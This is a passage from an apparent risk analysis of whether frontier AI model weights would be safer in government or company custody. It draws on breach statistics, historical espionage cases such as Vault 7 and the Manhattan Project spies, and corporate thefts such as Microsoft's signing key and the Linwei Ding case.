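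Both bases are valid, but they measure different things. Many of the government breaches with no recorded motive are probably mistakes, such as letters sent to the wrong person. Errors make up 31 percent of public-administration breaches, or about 750 cases. If none of these has a recorded motive, about 460 other breaches without one remain that may have been deliberate. The true espionage share of all government breaches would then be between 16 percent, if none of the 460 were spying, and 36 percent, if all of them were.

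The comparison changes again if we count cases instead of shares. Public administration has about 400 known espionage breaches. Manufacturing has at most about 410 (15 percent of 2,713), utilities at most about 420 (espionage accounts for 71 percent there), and information companies at most about 175. These are upper limits because Verizon doesn't report how many breaches in those sectors have a known motive. Private companies that own industrial designs or run power grids may therefore have as many recorded espionage breaches as governments, but we can't convert these counts to rates without knowing the number of organisations in each sector.

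The shares also change sharply from year to year. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that espionage's share of manufacturing breaches rose from 3 percent in Verizon's 2024 edition to 20 percent in the 2025 edition. It is 15 percent in the 2026 edition. Espionage itself may have increased, but a nearly sevenfold rise in one year also suggests that contributors changed or that investigators traced a few large campaigns. An estimate for model weights therefore shouldn't rest on a single edition.

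Verizon's closest measure of asset theft is its category of stolen data called "secrets", which is separate from personal data, passwords and internal documents. Secrets were taken in 30 percent of public-administration breaches and 68 percent of those at utilities. They are not among the four most common kinds of stolen data in information or manufacturing, so their shares there are at most 24 and 17 percent. The sectors rank in the same order for espionage, as one would expect. Verizon doesn't report whether the stolen secret was the organisation's most valuable one or a minor one.

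### Insiders and mistakes in government

Insiders are involved in 44 percent of breaches in public administration, compared with 11 percent at information companies. The public-administration figure is the most likely to alarm someone considering government custody of the weights. A copy in a government facility would add a new group of insiders.

Most of the 44 percent has little to do with theft. Mistakes account for about 31 of the 44 percentage points if insiders caused nearly all of the errors. Verizon found that 88 percent of government errors were misdelivery, meaning that someone sent data to the wrong recipient, and attributed 91 percent of errors to carelessness. Misdelivery has many chances to happen because agencies send so many letters and forms to the public. An agency is unlikely to send model weights, a file of several terabytes, to the wrong person this way.

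The remaining 13 points or so are mainly deliberate misuse of access, most of which isn't theft. In 82 percent of government misuse cases, staff mishandled data, for example by sending it through an unauthorised channel or storing it where policy forbids. Only 18 percent involved someone abusing their access for improper ends, usually personal gain. Taking 18 percent of the 13 points gives about 2 percent of all public-administration breaches. This figure is rough because both shares are rounded, but it is a better starting point than 44 percent for thinking about an insider who steals a valuable asset. Mishandling could still matter for weights, since a copy on an unapproved system is easier for someone else to take.

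Cyentia Institute similarly found that, across all sectors, insider misuse never ranked higher than fourth among its incident patterns and has become less common over the years. But these frequencies come from ordinary organisations, where a malicious employee typically has access to customer records or a payroll system. They don't measure how hard a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit someone with access to frontier weights.

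### Comparing government with companies

Disclosure rules are the clearest source of bias in the comparison. Cyentia Institute found that the public sector has had very many incidents for its number of organisations, which it attributes to disclosure requirements that typically exceed those in the private sector. Verizon adds that government bodies must often report more types of incident, and in more detail. The US federal incident counts in the next section also come from compulsory reporting.

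A modest difference in disclosure could reverse the order. The recorded chance of a breach is 10.9 percent for government bodies and 8.4 percent for information companies. If government bodies disclosed every incident and the companies disclosed about three-quarters of theirs, the true rates would be equal. If the companies disclosed less than that, the companies' rate would be higher. A disclosure rate below three-quarters is plausible, because a company that doesn't have to report a theft of its own trade secrets has good reasons to stay silent. The actual disclosure rate is hard to know because some thefts never become public.

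Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to reach its dataset, and far fewer contributors supply it with government cases than with private-sector cases. A theft from a nuclear weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency is the kind of event that would stay classified. Secrecy may therefore hide the few government incidents that resemble a theft of weights, while disclosure rules inflate the count of minor ones.

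A frontier developer's 23 percent is adjusted for size and the public sector's 10.9 percent is not, so the developer's apparently doubled risk is not a like-for-like comparison. The public sector includes town councils as well as defence ministries, and agencies have no revenue in the ordinary sense. Applying the developer's size multiplier to a very large agency would give about 27 percent, but this assumes that budget is related to breach risk in the same way as company revenue, which nobody has shown. Verizon's data can't settle the matter, because the organisation's size is unknown in 93 percent of its public-administration breaches.

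These data are best treated as weak evidence about the risk to model weights. In Cyentia's charts, the public sector's rate is roughly 0.9 to 1.3 times that of information companies, and plausible differences in disclosure are enough to move the ratio to either side of 1. An analyst could reasonably start with a ratio of 1, treat differences between the sector averages as noise, and adjust the ratio using the records of institutions that guarded comparable assets. The size figures are slightly stronger evidence because the largest companies show a higher chance of an incident in every edition and with both denominators. However, they also cover incidents of every kind, not specifically the theft of a guarded file.

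## How government agencies have protected secrets

Government agencies handle email and forms on ordinary networks connected to the internet, and do secret work on classified networks kept apart from it. The strictest classified networks have no outside connection at all (an air gap). Cyentia Institute puts the annual chance of an incident in the public sector at 10.9 percent, but that figure comes from public records, so it must mostly describe ordinary networks. A government copy of model weights would more likely sit on a classified network, as o3 does at Los Alamos. The 10.9 percent rate doesn't apply there, but classified networks have leaked too, and some of the losses were very large.

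### Ordinary agency networks

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires US agencies to report their cyber incidents, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sends Congress the annual total. *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report* (Livesay, 2024) gives 32,211 incidents for fiscal year 2023, up 9.9 percent from 29,319 the year before. Security Magazine reported 31,107 for 2018 and 28,581 for 2019, so the 2023 total was 3.5 percent above the 2018 total.

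These totals are a poor measure of theft because they include phishing emails and employees who broke their agency's rules on computer use. OMB classed only 11 of the 2023 incidents as major, which roughly means that they were likely to harm national security or the public, or exposed the personal data of at least 100,000 people. Dividing 11 by the roughly 96 agencies that took part in OMB's risk reviews in the late 2010s gives about 0.11 major incidents per agency a year. That is close to Cyentia's figure, but probably by coincidence, since the two use different definitions. The rate also varies widely between agencies, because a large department runs far more systems than a small commission.

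Audits describe agencies' defences rather than their losses, and recent audits have found those defences poor. More than 75 percent of federal civilian agencies missed a deadline to adopt secure cloud settings, as Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who conducted the audit, noted that CISA issued the order but has no power to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that none of 24 agencies had fully adopted selected practices for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Inspectors at the Small Business Administration found that the agency had security policies but didn't apply them consistently, according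 to SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* evaluation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received similar criticism in October 2026, though its chief information officer objected that the auditors had overlooked significant improvements, as FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (2026) reported.

Nobody has shown how much an agency's theft rate falls when its audit results improve, so these findings can't be converted into a breach rate. They do suggest that agencies may fail to secure something even when a central order requires it.

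The clearest theft of an asset from an ordinary government network was at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran background checks for much of the government. In 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had taken the investigation files of 21.5 million people. US officials blamed China. The intruders had copied the files in the summer of 2014, but OPM didn't notice until April 2015. Before then, its inspector general had recommended that it consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid security authorisation.

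The OPM theft also made other agencies easier to attack. The stolen files list applicants' debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a foreign intelligence service can use to choose whom to approach. A breach of an unclassified network can therefore raise the insider risk on a classified one, even if no data crosses between them.

Three years after the OPM breach, a White House review rated about three-quarters of agency security programmes "at risk" or "at high risk". It also found that many agencies couldn't tell when hackers were stealing large amounts of data, as PubKGroup's *Federal Agencies Remain Highly Vulnerable to Data Breaches Three Years After OPM* reported. This weakness would matter a great deal for model weights, because terabytes of data leaving the network are one of the few signs of theft a defender can look for. The official ratings then improved quickly. Security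 Magazine reported that 72 agencies were rated "Managing Risk" in fiscal 2019, up from 33 two years earlier.

The SolarWinds campaign began soon afterwards. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds's network-monitoring product. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers went on to exploit. FireEye, a private security firm, was the first to notice. It found the hackers in its own systems that December, about nine months after the first infected updates went out. The better ratings evidently had not measured the ability to detect such capable intruders.

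The counts of nine agencies and 100 companies breached through SolarWinds don't give breach rates for government and industry, because the hackers chose their targets from a long list of customers they could already reach. Like the Salesloft Drift thefts, the nine agency breaches are also closer to one event than to separate ones.

The Department of Energy reported in 2020 that the SolarWinds malware had reached only its business networks. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Their victims included the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos. Microsoft linked the attacks to three groups based in China. The department said a very small number of its systems were affected, and press reports mentioned no known loss of classified information. The flaws were in copies of SharePoint that customers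 ran on their own servers, and the department credited its limited losses partly to its use of the cloud version, which stores data on Microsoft's servers.

Several more agencies reported or confirmed intrusions in autumn 2026:

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was reportedly investigating a breach of the National Crime Information Center, the database that police forces across the country use to share warrants and records. Sabin (2026), in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*, counted it as the bureau's second hack in three months. In September a group called ShinyHunters had broken into the FBI's job site and allegedly taken information on every FBI employee, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*.
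- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found a breach in a system for analysing public sources. In Starks (2026), *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, a person familiar with the breach said that it had not touched classified networks. A security adviser at the company Huntress pointed out that analysts' searches on such a system can still reveal what the agencies want to know.
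- The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took systems offline after an intruder reached some of them. Investigators had no evidence that the intruder had reached its main database of banks' reports, as Greig (2026) noted in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. Chinese state-backed groups stand accused of breaching the Treasury in both 2024 and 2025.

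At the CIA and the Treasury, the intruders apparently did not get the most valuable asset. The FBI cases might count as asset thefts if the reports are right, because the crime database and a complete staff list are among the bureau's more sensitive holdings. On the public record, agencies lose data from ordinary networks every year, including to state hackers, but a loss as damaging as OPM's is rare. Anyone who stored model weights on such a network would be relying on intruders to go after something else.

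### Classified and isolated networks

Remote attackers have had much less visible success against classified networks. In the best-known intrusion, in 2008, a flash drive carried a foreign intelligence agency's malware onto a laptop at a US military base in the Middle East, and the malware spread from there into classified systems. Most of the large losses since then involved someone with authorised access. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network in 2010, and Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a vast collection from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Documents differ from weights, though, because each page is useful alone.

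State hacking tools are a closer match to model weights because they are software, they are expensive to develop, and a thief can use them immediately. The two main US agencies that build them have each lost a large collection.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for hackers they associate with the NSA. A release in April 2017 included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, and the NotPetya attack used it in June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Patches limit the damage from stolen hacking tools, but AI developers have no equivalent for stolen weights.

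How the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools has not been publicly established. An insider might have taken them, or an NSA operator might have left them on a machine used to launch attacks, where an adversary found them. The answer matters for protecting model weights because theft by an insider would point to failures of vetting and monitoring, while an abandoned copy would show the risk of taking a secret out of secure storage to use it.

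The record is much fuller for the CIA's tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017 under the name Vault 7, because the agency investigated its own breach. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The report couldn't give a narrower range because the network used to develop the tools had no system for monitoring user activity.

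The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force report called daily security practices at the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on copying data to removable drives, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Most of the center's sensitive tools were not compartmented, so a person working on one could reach many others. Yet the network had passed its certification and met every CIA requirement in force at the time. The agency's main office network, which held less sensitive material, already had the monitoring that this one lacked, so the more sensitive network was the less secure of the two.

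The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. If the thief had given the tools to another state instead, the reviewers wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's specialised systems. According to a Washington Post account quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, the publication caused the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations. In 2024 a court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

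The review offers weak evidence that the size of model weights may make them harder to steal. The CIA kept the finished versions of its tools in a folder called Gold, which took up several terabytes, about the size of a frontier model. The reviewers believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder, partly because its size made it harder to export and partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of the tools. But the folder was also better protected than the rest, so we can't tell how much its size helped. If the true loss was nearer 34 terabytes, the folder's size would not have stopped the thief from taking it.

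### A rate for hacking tools

If the NSA and the CIA each held a valuable collection of tools from 2006 to 2025, the two published thefts give a rate of 0.05 per custodian-year (2 thefts in 40 custodian-years). The starting year is an assumption, because neither agency has published when its collection became worth stealing.

Including two borderline cases could double the rate. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home about 50 terabytes of material over two decades. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, pleaded guilty in 2017 to keeping classified material at his home. Prosecutors didn't show that Martin had passed anything on, and officials never confirmed news reports that Russian hackers had reached an NSA employee's home computer. Whether to include the two cases depends on whether theft means removing material from the agency or requires that someone else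 obtained the tools.

The denominator is just as debatable. Starting with the two agencies because they had famous thefts repeats the error of counting only victims. Other states also build hacking tools. Suppose that eight of their agencies, an invented figure, held comparable collections over the same 20 years. At least one of them also had a loss, since in 2019 someone published the tools of a hacking group that researchers tie to Iran.

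| What the analyst counts | Thefts | Custodian-years | Thefts per custodian-year | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published thefts from the NSA and CIA | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 39% |
| The same, plus Martin and Pho | 4 | 40 | 0.10 | 63% |
| Published thefts from ten agencies (eight invented) | 3 | 200 | 0.015 | 14% |

Each figure has a wide margin of error from chance alone. With two events in 40 custodian-years, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.18 thefts per custodian-year. A rate of a few percent a year seems reasonable, with the strong reservation that it includes only thefts that became public. It also describes thefts of software that one person could carry out on a drive, from agencies that, in the CIA's case at least, did not enforce their own best practices.

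### Insiders as a rate

The people responsible in the Vault 7, Manning, Snowden and Martin cases had all passed government vetting. The longest official record of how often this happens is a collection of cases of Americans involved in espionage since 1947, kept by a research centre of the US defence department. Its 2017 edition, by Katherine Herbig, covers 209 people up to 2015, or about three a year.

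The number of people with security clearances has varied, and figures for the early decades are poor, but 3.5 million is a fair guess for the average. Over 69 years, that comes to about 240 million person-years, so the 209 known spies amount to just under one per million cleared people per year. Some of the 209 had no clearance, which makes the rate slightly too high, but uncaught spies make it too low, perhaps by a lot.

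This figure can't be applied directly to a team guarding weights, because most cleared people have no access to anything a foreign service would take risks to get. The rate must be higher among the few who do. People usually look for that rate in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, which advocates of a government project for advanced AI often cite as their model.

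At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people. Historians have named seven people who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall and Alan Nunn May, the machinist David Greenglass, and Oscar Seborer, George Koval and Russell McNutt, who had technical jobs. An eighth source, who supplied data on plutonium, remains unidentified. Eight people is about 0.006 percent of peak employment, but Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources. The Soviet Union copied that design for its first test in 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that without the spies it would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

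Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes a much higher figure, with about 0.5 percent of the US staff who have access to an AI company's most useful secrets leaking them, willingly or under coercion. He describes this as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees. That would mean five spies, but he doesn't name them or explain how he chose the group.

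The known spies amount to a share close to this only on a generous count. Ranked by seniority, Fuchs belongs in the top 1,000, and May, who worked in the allied laboratory in Canada, probably does too. Hall, who was 19 when he started spying, and Greenglass, who made parts in a workshop, do not, so the share is nearer 0.2 percent. Dean instead defines his group by access, which would include Hall and Greenglass, since both knew important parts of the bomb's design. But if a machinist had enough access to qualify, so did many other people, and the group must be larger than 1,000. Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs, had somewhat over 2,000 staff in 1945, and four of the known spies worked there, which is again about 0.2 percent.

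A range of 0.2 to 0.5 percent thus seems defensible for people close to the secret, with Dean's figure at the top of it. Undiscovered spies would raise it. But the range may be too high for today, because Soviet communism attracted many scientists in the 1940s and few rival governments now have a comparable appeal. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026) suggests a newer motive, fear of what AI might do. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, advises US officers to appeal to that fear when they try to recruit foreign AI specialists. A foreign service could make the same appeal to specialists in the United States.

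The range is hundreds of times higher than the defence department's series implies. That series shows about one new spy per million people a year, so if we assume for illustration that a typical spy stays active for five years, about 0.0005 percent of people are spying at any time. Missed cases could account for part of the gap, but most of it probably reflects how hard a foreign service tries, and the Soviet Union tried very hard to get the bomb.

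The useful quantity for a custodian is the chance that at least one person with access is compromised. If each of n people has an independent chance p of being compromised, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attacks.

| People with access | p = 0.01% | p = 0.2% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
| 200 | 2% | 33% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 86% | 99% |

Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company could interact with its weights in late 2024. At that size, the choice between 0.2 and 0.5 percent hardly changes the result, and cutting the number to 20, near the limit that some of RAND's experts wanted, changes it far more. The formula somewhat overstates the chance that an employee is compromised, because spies come in clusters. Greenglass was recruited by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and Fuchs's sister helped him meet his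 courier. A compromised employee also might not be able to steal the weights. Dean's estimate concerns techniques, about a kilobyte of which could be worth stealing. He puts the weights at 2 terabytes, two billion times as much data, so an insider would also need a way past the controls on copying.

### The case for government custody

Governments have defensive tools that companies lack, and famous leaks make these tools look less effective than they are. The most obvious is vetting. Investigators can question an applicant's neighbours, examine finances and foreign contacts, and repeat the process for as long as the person has access. The defence department's series can't be used to measure how well vetting works, because it includes no comparable group of unvetted people. If vetting kept out nine out of ten would-be spies, only the remaining tenth could appear in the record.

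Vetting sometimes misses people who become disloyal after they join. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994, passed two polygraph tests in that time. The CIA's Vault 7 reviewers found that the agency had missed warning signs, in part because its medical, personnel and security offices didn't combine what they knew. The Manhattan Project had a similar problem because army intelligence and the FBI, which shared responsibility for catching spies, distrusted each other. Its director, General Leslie Groves, later said that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks rather than on finding disloyal employees.

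Companies can't match governments at counterintelligence. The United States identified Klaus Fuchs by decrypting Soviet intelligence cables and matching a code name to his travels. A government can discover a theft by spying on the thief, even when its own logs contain no trace of it. An AI company has to wait for a government to tell it, and the government might not want to reveal how it knows.

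Physical isolation also has a good record against remote attack. In the major public US cases, the loss of a prized asset from an isolated network involved an insider or a device that someone carried in. Attackers can still use the hardware and software supply chain, and isolation is practical only for a custodian that can do without the internet. A laboratory can isolate a model that only its own scientists use, but a company can't isolate one that serves customers. The advantage therefore comes partly from how the custodian uses the model, and a company that kept a copy on an equally isolated network would get the same benefit for that copy.

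Legal powers deter some people. Someone who passes defence secrets to a foreign government can face life in prison, or death in some cases, while someone who steals a company's trade secrets for a foreign government faces at most 15 years. However, prosecutors need evidence they are willing to use in court. Decrypted cables identified Hall as well as Fuchs, but Hall didn't confess, and the government let him go rather than disclose that it could read Soviet messages. The cables became public in 1995.

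### Secrets that appear to have held

A fair count of custodian-years must include secrets that governments successfully kept. There is no publicly known theft of the codes that authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for about seven years before acknowledging the programme in 1988. Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project while it was under way. The project also kept the bomb's design from Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies obtained it, so whether the project counts as a success depends on which attacker is being considered.

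British codebreaking in the Second World War shows how a list of well-kept secrets can include one that leaked. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park or handled its results, yet Germany never realised how thoroughly Britain was reading its Enigma messages, and the British public learned of it only in 1974. A historian compiling such a list in 1980 would probably have put Bletchley Park at the top. But John Cairncross, who worked there, had passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

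A government's calculated breach rate can be too high or too low. Secrets that an agency has protected perfectly may still be unknown to outsiders, who then can't include them in the denominator, so the rate comes out too high. Outsiders also miss thefts that the agency never noticed or has classified, which makes the rate too low. Companies have both problems, but governments have the legal means to hide their successes and failures for longer. Seborer's role at Los Alamos became public only in 2019, some 74 years after the first atomic test.

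## How technology companies have protected source code, designs and keys

Technology companies resemble the likely holders of model weights more closely than government agencies do, and some of them already hold weights. Google trains its own frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out data centres where other developers train and run theirs. These companies have also spent decades guarding assets that a thief can copy, such as source code, chip designs and cryptographic keys. The table lists well-documented cases since 2009 in which someone took, or at least gained access to, such an asset.

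| Company | What the intruder took or reached | Intruder | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Intellectual property, reportedly including login code | Group based in China | Not published | Google |
| RSA, 2011 | Secret numbers behind its login devices | Probably the same group | Probably days or weeks | RSA |
| FireEye, 2020 | Hacking tools for testing clients' defences | Russian foreign intelligence | Up to nine months | FireEye |
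| Nvidia, 2022 | Passwords, source code and internal files | Lapsus$, an extortion group | Not published | Nvidia |
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs | An employee | 19 months | Google, after a tip |
| Microsoft, by 2023 | A key for forging logins | Probably the group that attacked Google in 2009 | Unknown, possibly years | US State Department |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Some source code | Russian foreign intelligence | About seven weeks | Microsoft |

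### Thefts by outsiders

In mid-December 2009, an intern on Google's security team spotted an intruder moving quickly through employees' computers and called over the manager, Heather Adkins, according to Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*. Four weeks later, Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the intruder had stolen intellectual property and that the same campaign had hit at least twenty other large companies. The attackers wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers wrote it and how the companies managed their keys, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

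Google was the campaign's only victim to both confirm the attack and publicly blame China. An analyst who relied on such statements would have counted one victim out of more than twenty. We don't know how many of the others lost anything as valuable as what Google lost.

The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every minute or so. Tens of millions of people used them. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, so a thief who has the seed can calculate the same codes. In 2011 intruders stole seeds from RSA. Within months, attackers used the stolen data against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and RSA offered to replace customers' tokens.

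FireEye investigates breaches for other companies. Hackers stole the tools it used to imitate attackers. Its staff became suspicious when someone registered a second phone to an employee's login account, and their inquiry exposed the SolarWinds campaign. FireEye published hundreds of technical signatures so that others could recognise the stolen tools. Both RSA and FireEye could reduce the value of what was stolen from them, which the owner of stolen weights cannot do.

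In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, which designs the processors used to train most frontier models. Nvidia confirmed that attackers had taken passwords and proprietary information, and the group published some of the company's source code. In 2023 a London jury found that two British teenagers had taken part in the group's hacks. If the group's claim was true, attackers far less capable than a state intelligence service copied about half the 2 terabytes that Dean estimates a frontier model's weights occupy.

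Two organisations probably account for five of the six outside attacks in the table. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that industry researchers link Storm-0558, the Chinese group that used Microsoft's stolen key, to the attacks on Google in 2009 and RSA in 2011. The US government attributes both the SolarWinds campaign and the later intrusion into Microsoft's source code to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. These thefts therefore aren't independent, and a company's record depends heavily on whether one of a few persistent groups wants something it has.

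### Google's rebuild

After the 2009 attack, Google redesigned its internal network on the principle of zero trust, under which a connection gets no special privileges for coming from inside the company. It published the first description of this system, BeyondCorp, in 2014, and the work took most of a decade, according to *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026). Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2022), has presented the attack as a mistake others can learn from.

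The Cyber Safety Review Board described in more detail the changes to Google's login system, which issues each user a token, a piece of data that other services accept as proof of identity. As far as possible, Google began recording each token in a database when issuing it, so that it can reject any token it never issued. It also shortened the life of the tokens it does not record, automated the replacement of its cryptographic keys where it could, and added a second login step that relies on a physical device.

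No outsider is publicly known to have taken an asset of comparable value from Google since 2009. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because 16 years without a known theft is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.19 thefts a year under the rule of three. Most of the favourable accounts of the rebuild come from Google's own executives. The Board's account is more independent, but it relied on a briefing from Google and describes the company's defences rather than its losses.

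### Microsoft's signing key

A signing key is a secret number that a login system uses to mark its tokens as genuine. Anyone who has the key can forge a token for any user whose account depends on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board called such keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels" for a cloud provider. The theft of Microsoft's key is therefore one of the clearest cases of asset theft at any technology company.

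Microsoft created the key in 2016 for its consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys in that system by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage, so the old key still worked two years later. A separate flaw led Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted business email service, to accept tokens signed with the consumer key, so Storm-0558 could use the key to access essentially any account there.

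The group began using the key by 15 May 2023. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion on 15 June because it had paid extra for a detailed log of access to its mailboxes and had written its own alert to search that log. Few if any of the other victims had the log. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June.

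Microsoft has never established how or when the key left its systems. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Its leading theory in 2024 was that the key had ended up by mistake in a less protected part of the network, where Storm-0558 reached it in 2021 through an engineer's account. The engineer worked for a company Microsoft had just bought and had connected a laptop that was already compromised. Microsoft found no record of the key in that part of the network. If the theory is right, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

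The State Department could catch the group only because the group had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers. A thief who steals model weights doesn't need to contact the owner again, so the best chance of detecting the theft is during the copying. That requires monitoring outgoing traffic and keeping logs, and Microsoft didn't have the logs it needed for its most sensitive key.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended keeping keys in isolated systems such as hardware security modules, but acknowledged that ordinary modules might not work at a large provider's scale. Model weights would be even harder to protect in a similar device because they are much larger than keys.

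Microsoft also published a mistaken explanation in September 2023, writing that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. In the meantime, customers had reason to believe Microsoft had found and closed the gap. A developer that keeps weights with a cloud provider would likewise depend on the provider to explain how a breach happened and whether the gap was closed.

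### Access to Microsoft's source code

A second group of state hackers broke into Microsoft before the Board had finished its review. In late November 2023 hackers from Russia's SVR guessed the password of an old test account and used its permissions to read the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024 and reported a week later that it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems (Microsoft, 2024). On 8 March it reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). The company was still trying to evict them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024).

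This may not count as asset theft, because Microsoft reported access to the code but not how much the hackers copied or which products it belonged to. Two earlier cases are similarly doubtful. The SolarWinds hackers downloaded parts of the code for Microsoft's cloud and email products in 2020, and Lapsus$ published code from its Bing search engine in 2022. Microsoft said in 2022 that it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security. A partial copy of Bing's code would be of little use to a competitor without Microsoft's data and computers, while a complete copy of a model's weights is useful by itself.

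### Insiders who take designs

Employees who steal designs don't need to break in, so the defences that Google built after 2009 do less to stop them. The best-documented recent case involved Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, including specifications for two generations of Google's own AI chips. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported that a later indictment raised the number of files to more than 1,000.

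Google used software to monitor file transfers and logged employees' activity. Ding got around the monitoring by pasting material into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. While he spent five months in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door so he appeared to be at work. Google detected another upload in December 2023, but Ding told its investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

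Three weeks later, according to The Wire China, Google received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had pitched his own AI company to investors. Google's staff then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first upload. By then he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The logs had contained enough detail to reconstruct the theft, but nobody had searched back through them when Google first caught him.

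A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

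The judge's description of the theft suggests that Google's defences were weak, since a feeble effort succeeded for a year and a half. Ding's sentence also seems a weak deterrent compared with the 40 years that Joshua Schulte received for the CIA theft and other crimes. But none of the trade secrets in the original indictment was a set of model weights, although Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI models. His method suited documents and would not have worked for a file of several terabytes.

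Two other companies central to the AI chip industry have had similar losses. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing details of the newest manufacturing process at TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. One had left TSMC for a supplier of chip-making equipment. TSMC's monitoring had detected unusual access to files. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print those chips, disclosed in early 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia.

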